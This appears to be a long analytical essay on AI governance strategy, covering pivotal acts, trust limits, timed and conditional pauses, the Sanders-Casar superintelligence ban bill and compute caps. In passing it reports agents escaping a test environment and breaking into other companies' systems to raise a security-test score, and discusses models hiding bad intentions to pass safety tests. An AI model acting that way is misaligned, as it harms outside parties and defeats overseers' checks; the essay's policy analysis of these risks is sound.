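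Researchers disagree about how far developers can raise the trust limit. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) argues that developers only have to carry trust across the small gap between each model and the next, so a method doesn't have to work on both an old model and a vastly more capable one. Developers can also attack their own models, set traps for them and examine their internal workings. One commenter agreed that such methods raise the limit but doubted that they remove the danger, because a clever enough model would eventually get past them. Another pointed out that developers' tests rely heavily on models being unable to hide bad intentions, an assumption that becomes less reliable as models improve. Even with gradual progress, the plan works only if AI becomes useful enough for the pivotal act before it becomes too dangerous to trust.

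The plan works in the narrow band, but the developer can easily miss that band. If the opposition gains two levels before the developer acts, the act will require a level-16 AI and will no longer be possible, so the developer has to extend trust faster than rivals improve.

*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) describes the kind of project MIRI hoped would do this, one with trustworthy leadership, strong security and a lead long enough to spend a lot of time on safety. The project would build an AI with the minimum ability needed to end the immediate danger, because every extra capability would make alignment harder. In the model, this means choosing the act with the lowest $A$. MIRI believed no existing project met its conditions.

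### How long one act protects

A high ceiling lets the developer pull far enough ahead to carry out the act, but it also leaves room for others to overtake later. Suppose the developer stays at the trust limit while other people secretly rebuild. The developer can keep suppressing them only while they are at least $M$ levels behind. If the act leaves them at level $R'$ and they then gain $g$ levels a year, it protects the world for

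$$\frac{T - M - R'}{g}$$

years. With the narrow-band numbers, the developer loses the necessary margin once a rival reaches level 11. If the act stops rivals for a moment but leaves them at level 10, and they gain one level a year, it protects the world for one year. If it sets them back to level 5, it protects for six years, or two if AI makes their research three times faster.

The developer can extend this period by learning to trust more powerful systems. But if machine intelligence has any finite ceiling, greater ability can't protect the world forever, because a rival who also reaches the ceiling is just as capable. The developer would have to keep everyone else from reaching it, perhaps by controlling the world's chips permanently, which is closer to governing the world than to carrying out a single act.

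Time might run short even with no rivals left. The people controlling the winning AI could disagree about what to do with it, or fear losing control to one another. If they rushed to build a more powerful successor and gave it the wrong goals, the act would have replaced one race with another. MIRI's 2017 plan tried to avoid this by using the act to start a stable period in which humanity could work out what it wants without hurrying. It is hard to tell in advance whether an act would lead to such a period, since that depends on politics as much as on technology.

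The length of the protected period matters less if researchers run as software. At 10,000 times human speed, each could do 10,000 years of thinking in one year. Their experiments would still take time, and so would persuading everyone else of their conclusions.

### What the plan does to the people who make it

Planning a pivotal act can do harm long before a laboratory is able to carry one out. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, considers an institution that intends to shut down all other advanced AI projects by force. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, so other institutions would be reluctant to work with it. As it grew, its staff would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If they got hold of a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves.

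Rival companies would also hear about the plan, because people change jobs, and they would fear for their property and even their physical safety. Critch expects them to respond by racing harder and taking more risks.

In the threshold model, fear makes $R$ rise faster, and haste leaves less time to raise $T$. Rivals who start at level 10 and gain one level a year take a year to reach level 11, where the narrow band closes. If fear makes them 50% faster, they get there in eight months.

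Critch also thinks the usual argument for such acts contains a mistake. He accepts that if the world lets other projects continue, one will probably build an AI that causes human extinction, but he doesn't think it follows that the first group with a safe AI has to stop them on its own. The group could show influential outsiders who had doubted the danger what its technology can do, and those outsiders could help regulate it. He even supports developing ways to shut down runaway AI by disabling hardware, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to use them.

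Some readers thought this was too optimistic about outsiders. One commenter wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," and added that people who favour pivotal acts are more pessimistic about convincing global institutions. Another suggested that supporters of pivotal acts know their plan will probably fail but think regulation is even less likely to work.

Yudkowsky made a different objection in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He asked who would run the network of shutdown devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had deliberately chosen a frightening example because proposals sound less scary when they are vague. Another commenter doubted that such a network could stay secure, since any system complex enough to detect rogue AI is probably complex enough for a rogue AI to hack.

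Yudkowsky is right that a pivotal process could also require force, but that doesn't make it any wiser for a laboratory to act alone. A government that joins the effort no longer resists it, which lowers $R$. In a comment on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, one reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a group with unlimited ability of either kind wouldn't need the other, but any realistic plan needs some of both. If the ceiling on machine intelligence is low, technical ability can't provide the margin, so anyone who wants to stop every dangerous project has to rely mainly on politics.

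### Many small steps instead of one

A high ceiling doesn't guarantee that anyone will get the margin. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" eventually and thinks humanity would almost certainly lose control to an extremely powerful AI with the wrong goals. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) doubts that one system will be that far ahead of everything else. He expects that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with a spectacular new technology, slightly weaker AIs would already have transformed research or killed us in more mundane ways. In the model, this means the opposition improves along with the leader.

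He therefore considers the search for a single pivotal act misguided. Trustworthy AI could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the dangers convincingly, and use up the opportunities a rogue AI would need for explosive growth. Improvements far too small to count as pivotal acts can add up. About 110 of them, each as large as the step from 50% to 51%, would together multiply the odds of success by 81. This assumes that their effects don't overlap, which is unlikely for 110 measures aimed at the same problem.

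Defenders of pivotal acts reply that small steps may not matter if one AI can outgrow everyone else. Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the world's productive capacity and doubles it every month, while the rest of the world doubles its own every two months. The project catches up in about 20 months. To be safe, the world needs a way to stop every project that starts growing this fast, and setting up such a safeguard looks a lot like a pivotal act.

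It is hard to outgrow the whole world for that long, though. Companies and countries grow fastest by trading, and they usually slow down once they make up a large share of the market. A project that needed suppliers and customers would run into the same limit, but one whose AI could run its own mines and factories might not. An AI that could do this is more plausible if the ceiling on machine intelligence is high, so the case for some decisive step is stronger then.

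Even if a decisive step is necessary, a single developer may be the wrong one to take it. Christiano points out that an AI company with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate any other policy, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He expects them to respond strongly and effectively. He thinks getting governments to adopt such restrictions in the ordinary way would be an unusual success by historical standards, but more realistic than seizing the power to impose them.

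Christiano's case is strong as long as rivals stay close in capability. It would be weaker if AI sped up research so much that a lead of a few months became decisive, although governments would still have strong reasons to intervene before that happened.

### From pivotal acts to an international halt

MIRI, which did much of the thinking about pivotal acts, has since changed its strategy. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) explains that MIRI used to have much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous AI than in an international agreement. In 2023, it prioritized policy and public communication over research, and its main aim became an agreement between major governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

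MIRI turned to policy work partly because it had become more pessimistic about anyone finding technical solutions in time. It had already concluded in 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed. It was also surprised by how seriously policymakers and the public took the risk of extinction after the release of ChatGPT. In terms of the threshold model, MIRI became more pessimistic about raising $T$ and less pessimistic about political support. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but less unlikely to fail than the alternatives.

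MIRI didn't abandon every pivotal act. According to the 2024 update, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares thought people shouldn't attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Arbital lists powerful enough enhancement as a potential pivotal act, and an agreed halt would leave time to develop it without first building a dangerous AI.

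*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) develops MIRI's new aim into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, and the coalition's members could disrupt projects that refused to stop. This is very close to a pivotal process. It still relies on force as a last resort, as Yudkowsky thought any real solution would, but states would use that force under an agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

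### The leads that developers have

The margin a developer could get depends partly on how far ahead it is now. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By that estimate, a leading American company is at most about six months ahead of its nearest rival, which may well be another American company. The estimate is from November 2025, so the gap could be different in late 2026, and outsiders can't see how capable unreleased systems are.

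Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, a six-month lead gives a developer about three times as much effective compute as its nearest rival. That hardly seems enough to overpower every government and every other AI company.

The gap could widen if AI speeds up its own development. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that leaders of AI companies think this has begun. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls the present "the foothills of the singularity". Suppose a company's research speeds up once its AI reaches a certain level, and a rival reaches that level six months after the leader. By the time the rival speeds up, a leader making three years of progress per year will be about 32 times ahead in effective compute, and one making ten years of progress per year will be 100,000 times ahead. In Davidson and Houlden's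 model, most runs reached three years of progress in a year, but far fewer reached ten.

A 100,000-fold lead might provide the margin a pivotal act needs if the ceiling is high enough. If the ceiling is only 100 times the level at which research speeds up, the leader reaches it in about ten weeks. The rival catches up about eight months after the leader's research speeds up, and could do so sooner by copying the leader's methods or stealing its model.

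Speed also makes it harder to trust the AI. To use a 100,000-fold lead, the developer would have to check five years' worth of new systems in six months, with competitors close behind and governments increasingly alarmed. The developer could have AI do much of the checking, but would then have to trust that AI too.

States acting together would start with a larger lead. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. At the recent pace, that is about a hundredfold lead in effective compute, compared with about threefold for the United States alone. The two countries could also stop others with trade sanctions, export controls and intelligence agencies, without relying on an AI that nobody can trust.

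## Pausing AI development

A coalition of states able to halt AI development would have to decide how long to halt it. A timed pause ends on a set date. A conditional pause ends when developers or regulators meet a stated requirement, such as showing that new systems are safe. A permanent ban never ends, so it puts a legal limit on machine intelligence, however high the natural limit is. People often call all three a "pause", but their drawbacks are very different if the natural limit is low.

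### Timed pauses, conditional pauses and bans

In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to stop for at least six months, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. If machine intelligence has a low ceiling, a six-month pause delays its benefits by six months and gives ordinary institutions time to prepare. In The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives preparation as a reason for a possible slowdown, saying that society may need time to "harden" around new capabilities. If the ceiling is high, six months could easily be too short, and a timed pause ends on schedule even if nobody has learned to control a stronger system.

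A conditional pause can last until the problem it addresses is solved. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* quotes an open letter with over 50,000 signatories that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should do so if the capabilities are dangerous enough.

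If the ceiling on machine intelligence is high, the main weakness of a conditional pause is that a dangerous system might pass the tests. If the ceiling is low, the harm from the pause depends on the condition for ending it. Developers of limited AI may well be able to show that their systems stay under control. But if ending the pause requires public support, a frightened public could withhold it for decades after the danger had proved small.

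If the ceiling on machine intelligence is high, a permanent ban keeps people safe for as long as they enforce it, but they give up everything that more powerful AI could have done for them. If the ceiling is low, the effect of a ban depends on where lawmakers set the limit. A ban that covers only systems nobody could ever build imposes little burden beyond enforcement. If the legal limit is below the natural one, people permanently lose the benefits of any AI between the two and gain little safety.

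### When a year's pause pays

Suppose a pause makes catastrophe less likely only if the ceiling is high, but delays AI's benefits in either world. A year's pause is then worthwhile if

$$p \times \delta \times V > c$$

where $p$ is the credence in a high ceiling, $\delta$ is how much the year lowers the chance of catastrophe in that world, $V$ is the value at stake there, and $c$ is the cost of a year's delay. It is convenient to measure both $V$ and $c$ in years of AI's benefits.

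If a year's pause lowers the risk by 2 percentage points and 200 years of benefits are at stake, the pause is worth 0.02 × 200, or 4 years of benefits, in the high-ceiling world. If the pause costs one year of benefits, the planner should pause when the credence in a high ceiling is above 25%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the risk reduction and the stakes.

| Risk reduction from a year's pause | 50 years at stake | 200 years at stake | 1,000 years at stake |
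|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Never pays | 100% | 20% |
| 1 point | Never pays | 50% | 10% |
| 2 points | 100% | 25% | 5% |
| 5 points | 40% | 10% | 2% |

The threshold is proportional to the benefits lost. A pause that stopped only the largest training runs, and so lost half a year's benefits, would have a threshold of 12.5%. Delay may also lose less if the ceiling is low, because weaker AI does less good. If the loss is then a quarter as large, the planner compares $4p$ with $p + 0.25(1-p)$, and the threshold falls from 25% to about 8%.

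Each additional year of pausing has its own threshold, the minimum credence in a high ceiling that justifies it. Suppose the first year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points and each later year's reduction is 20% smaller than the one before. The thresholds for the first four years are then 25%, 31%, 39% and 49%, so a planner with 40% credence in a high ceiling should pause for three years.

The risk reduction is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and the effect depends on what researchers do in that year. If they can study only weak systems, and stronger ones fail in different ways, the reduction could be close to zero. In that case, even certainty that machine intelligence can go very high would not justify the pause.

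### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how long to delay superintelligence if only people alive today count. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%.

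Waiting lets safety research lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the yearly death rate before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after a successful one. Let $P_0$ be the risk of extinction from launching today, and let $r$ be the rate at which safety work shrinks it. Launching after $t$ years gives people an average of

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\,\frac{1-P_0e^{-rt}}{m_1}$$

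more years of life. The first term counts the years they live before the launch. The second counts the years after it, allowing for the chance of dying during the wait or in the launch itself. The total is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to about 19%. The formula gives these waiting times.

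| Risk if launched today | 1% of the risk removed per year | 10% removed per year | 50% removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If safety research is slow, waiting often isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is fast, it is soon finished. Bostrom also finds that the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years if people care 3% less about each successive year. Launching earlier becomes more attractive if life after the launch is assumed to be better as well as longer, or if extra weight is given to the old and the sick, who have less time to wait.

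The results depend heavily on what AI could do for medicine. If it added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would fall from 97% to 33%. With 10% of the risk removed each year, it would be best to launch once the risk fell to about 6%, so someone facing a 20% risk today would do best to wait almost 11 years instead of 8 months. A low ceiling might limit medicine this way, but it should also make extinction less likely, and at a 5% risk launching at once is still best under the formula. Hurrying looks worst if AI becomes able to kill everyone but can't do much about ageing, which is possible because ceilings can differ between domains and drug trials are slow.

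The results also depend on whose lives count. When the risk is 20%, each person loses about 27 of the 1,400 years at stake by waiting a year, so the wait has to lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. Even someone certain of a high ceiling would therefore gain almost nothing from a year's wait that lowered the risk by 2 points. Anyone who also counts future generations has much more at stake and can justify waiting longer. Bostrom left that analysis for later work, and in a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct.

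In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so he has more to gain from hurrying than most people, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Someone who thinks the danger is that great could accept Bostrom's formula and still want to wait years.

### Pausing late

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters a great deal. Before a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. He expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, then perhaps another year of fairly fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In this version of the model, it is often best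 to pause for a few months or years just before deployment, and sometimes to speed up development before that.

He also adds safety tests. The developer starts with seven equally likely values for the risk, from 1% to 99%, and runs another test each time safety work has cut the risk by a further 20%. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so a very dangerous system tends to fail repeatedly. The developer does best by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. This is a good argument for basing the length of a pause on test results instead of fixing it in advance. But it assumes that the tests measure the real risk, and a very capable AI might learn to pass them while still being dangerous.

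Pausing late is especially risky if the ceiling on machine intelligence is high. If AI has sped up its own development, a developer that hesitates for a few months could build a system it can't control. To pause, the developer also needs either a lead longer than the pause or an agreement with its rivals.

Governments would therefore have to build the means to pause well before they need them. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stresses that the employees aren't asking anyone to slow down now. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Governments would lose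 little by preparing this option if machine intelligence turns out to have a low ceiling, since nobody has to use it.

### A ban that has to last

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive into the far future. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals could keep it from destroying us, or people could reliably detect and disable the systems that would. The paper calls survival through a ban a cultural plateau, because society keeps AI at a safe level even though more powerful AI is scientifically possible.

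A natural limit on machine intelligence would hold without enforcement, but people could restart banned research in any year. A ban meant to protect humanity into the far future therefore has to be extremely stable. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly chance of collapse of about one in 9,500.

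Few political arrangements last as long as this ban would have to, and it would be harder than most to maintain. People would have to go on believing that AI is dangerous through long periods when, because of the ban, nothing terrible happened. An accident might win their support at first, but memories fade. Companies and governments would always be tempted to cheat, since the first to do so could gain the most. Enforcement would also become harder as technology improved. Bostrom warns that dangerous models might eventually run on consumer hardware, where no government could police them.

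A ban that collapses after a century could still be worth having, as a very long pause, if researchers used the time to learn how to build safe AI. Bostrom points out that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. The thousand-year requirement applies only to people who never expect powerful AI to become safe.

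### Keeping narrower AI

People lose less from a ban if they can keep most of AI's benefits. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes banning systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks this combination would let AI replace people altogether. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which might have one or two of these properties to a high degree but would remain under human control. He expects such tools to speed up science and medicine and to help people govern more powerful AI.

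Aguirre wants hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. He would also make developers of systems that combine all three properties strictly liable for any harm, while sheltering developers of more limited systems. He argues that solving alignment wouldn't be enough, because superhuman AI could still put a few companies in control of everyone else or provoke a war between states that feared losing the race. The pause he proposes could end, but the condition is very demanding. Humanity as a whole would have to make a deliberate decision to end it, once people understood the technology and could govern it.

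In the break-even formula, keeping Tool AI reduces the benefits lost to delay. If it provided 80% of the benefits, a year's pause on everything else would lose only 0.2 years of benefits, and the threshold credence would fall from 25% to 5%. That makes Aguirre's proposal attractive even to people who think the ceiling is probably low. But nobody knows what share of the benefits Tool AI would provide. Companies want autonomous, general systems because such systems can do whole jobs, so the combination the proposal forbids may also be the most valuable one. If Tool AI provided only 20% of the benefits, the threshold would still be 20%.

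The line may also be hard to maintain, because developers can combine narrow tools. Aguirre allows such combinations as long as people can still oversee them. However, some systems already act too independently. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems to get a better score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

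### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could do harm. One is that progress builds up during the pause and arrives all at once when it ends. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, and a three-year pause stops training runs but lets chips and algorithms improve at half the usual pace (half an order of magnitude a year). The first system trained afterwards could use about 32 times as much effective compute as the last one before the pause. Such a jump would be disruptive even if the ceiling on machine intelligence is low, though institutions could still cope. If the ceiling is high, developers could skip the intermediate systems they need for practice. Regulators could reduce this risk by raising the permitted limit gradually. If they tripled it every six months, it would take about a year and a half to rise 32-fold.

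Another objection is that a pause rewards whoever ignores it. In the letter that Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees say that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each spoken in favour of slowing down if others did too. If the ceiling on machine intelligence is low, whoever ignored the pause would gain customers and perhaps some military advantage, but others would have time to respond. If the ceiling is high, they might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

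Suppose a pause lowers the risk by 2 points if everyone obeys it but raises the risk by 3 points if a careless developer takes the lead. With an 80% chance that everyone obeys, the expected reduction is 1 point and the threshold credence doubles to 50%. If the chance is below 60%, the pause makes a high-ceiling world more dangerous. An enforceable agreement is therefore much better than a promise, but governments' ability to enforce one depends largely on their control of chips and large training runs. A leading developer that uses its lead to slow down avoids much of this problem, because its pause ends when a rival catches up.

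Other dangers also continue during a pause, including wars and engineered diseases that safe AI might have helped prevent. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these background risks against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. On this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows each year by a larger percentage than the yearly background risk. Thorstad's 20% risk per century is about 0.22% a year. If a launch now has an 80% chance of going well, another year has to raise that chance by only about 0.18 percentage points. This is roughly a tenth of the 1.9 points needed for waiting to benefit existing people on Bostrom's model, because Binder's model counts only humanity's survival and not the deaths of individuals during the wait. If machine intelligence has a low ceiling, AI would do less to reduce other dangers, so waiting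 would add less risk.

Finally, a pause may be hard to end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Officials could likewise postpone a launch each time its date arrived, especially if they were healthy enough to expect to live for decades more. If the ceiling on machine intelligence is low, a strict ban could also prevent the experiments that would reveal it, so people who wanted to lift the ban would have little evidence to offer.

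Even a small chance that a pause gets stuck weakens the case for it. Suppose a one-year pause has a 1% chance of lasting 50 years, and the extra years bring no further safety. The expected loss rises to 1.49 years of benefits, and the threshold credence for pausing rises from 25% to 37%. If the chance of getting stuck is 10%, the pause isn't worthwhile at any credence. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would reduce this risk, but if the ceiling is high, it would also give companies regular opportunities to end the pause too soon.

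### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. It would also ban superintelligence permanently and direct the United States to seek similar bans abroad. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

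*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to what a high-ceiling world makes possible. The other covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This second definition sets the legal limit at about human level. That leaves a useful safety margin if the natural ceiling is high, since nobody knows exactly where the danger starts, but it could forbid many of the most useful systems anyone will ever build if the ceiling is low.

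The bill also bans AI with any of six "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the AI's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that present systems already have some of these traits. Another trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI.

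Reason's criticism of the wording is convincing. A trait that every leading model has to some degree can't separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones, so lawmakers would need to set a threshold. Some supporters may be happy to stop today's leading models, but a conditional pause could do that without outlawing them indefinitely.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country alone, but thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better. By contrast, several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who, speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

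The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, which he thought some Republicans might support. Such a ban would leave most uses of AI alone while blocking one of the most likely routes to very high machine intelligence. But its drafters would have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement, and Reason notes that the original bill uses the term once without defining it.

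## Controlling computing power

Most proposals to limit AI set their limits in terms of computing power, or compute, because chips are easy to count, while self-improvement is hard to define and even harder to observe.

### Why governments can control chips

Chips are easier to control than algorithms, which an employee can memorise and take to another company. Chips are physical goods, so a seller can refuse to ship them and a customs officer can seize them. Leading models need thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are, and could find smaller ones through supply records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers. A handful of companies make the chips, and a few cloud providers own a large share of them.

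Governments can use export licences to keep chips away from particular buyers, and reporting rules to make developers disclose large training runs before they start. They can also set a training threshold, a size above which a run needs approval or is illegal. Regulators measure that size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Aguirre suggests enforcing caps on training and running AI partly through security features built into the chips, like those in phones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a treaty for a worldwide cap, modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

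Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do than how much compute goes into them. But nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a proxy.

### How fast a limit erodes

The proxy gets worse every year because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If training efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $F$ after

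$$\frac{\ln F}{\ln g}$$

years. At 3 times a year, it falls to a tenth after about 2.1 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 in 2024. At 6 times a year, the same fall takes about 1.3 years.

Estimates of $g$ vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6, but its methods give values from 1 to 50. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute and averages the results using subjective weights.

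This table shows how long a limit would last at each rate. The largest training runs had probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP by early 2026. Scher and colleagues propose the two smaller sizes as thresholds.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed falls to a tenth | $10^{24}$ FLOP does the work of $10^{26}$ | $10^{22}$ FLOP does the work of $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
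| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

It is hard to say which row is right. The research organisation Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. The rate may also depend on the size of the model. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7 times a year, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests it may be only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year, for models trained on $10^{16}$ FLOP. If small models benefit less, limits erode more slowly than the table suggests. But $10^{16}$ is a millionth of even the lower threshold, so this may not help much at the sizes regulators care about.

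Chips also get cheaper, so a dollar buys roughly 1.4 times as much computation each year. This makes a limit measured in FLOP cheaper to break, though it doesn't weaken the limit itself. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, it cuts the price of a fixed capability to a tenth in about 1.6 years.

Regulators could lower the limit every year to keep up, but they would soon be regulating ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If efficiency triples each year, the limit would have to fall below two H100s after two years and to about one after two and a half. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

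### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training helps both small and large developers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that each developer can get better performance for the same money, so the biggest spenders move further ahead.

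They write performance $p$ as a function of the money invested, $i$:

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Here $f_h$ converts money into computation, and $f_a$ converts computation into performance. Better chips improve $f_h$ and better algorithms improve $f_a$. Either way, a given level of performance costs less, and a given budget buys more performance.

Suppose a leading developer has 1,000 times as much compute as a small one, both budgets stay fixed, and efficiency triples each year for everyone. The small developer reaches the leader's present level of effective compute in 6.3 years. By then the leader has improved by the same factor, so it is still 1,000 times ahead.

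Leaders' budgets have been growing, though. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year while the small developer's stays fixed, the small developer will take about a year and a half longer to match a new system with each year that passes.

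New dangers are therefore likely to appear first in the systems of a few large developers. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing those developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, while others prepare for the same capabilities to spread.

### What a ceiling changes

That conclusion depends on the leaders being able to keep improving. Pilz and colleagues point out that many applications have a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves them very little. A ceiling can be technical, if a model has already extracted everything useful from its data, or practical, if better performance no longer helps with the task. Once the leaders are close to the ceiling, the performance effect fades but the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up.

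They are writing about individual applications, but the same reasoning should apply to a ceiling on machine intelligence as a whole. The table continues the example above with fixed budgets. It assumes that the low ceiling is 100 times the leader's present effective compute and that any more is useless.

| Years from now | Leader's useful advantage, low ceiling | Leader's useful advantage, high ceiling |
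|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 6 | 137 times | 1,000 times |
| 8 | 15 times | 1,000 times |
| 10 | 1.7 times | 1,000 times |
| 12 | None | 1,000 times |

If the ceiling is low, the leader reaches it after 4.2 years and the small developer after 10.5. Limits on the largest training runs then serve little purpose, because the leaders gain nothing from larger runs and everyone else can reach the ceiling with smaller ones.

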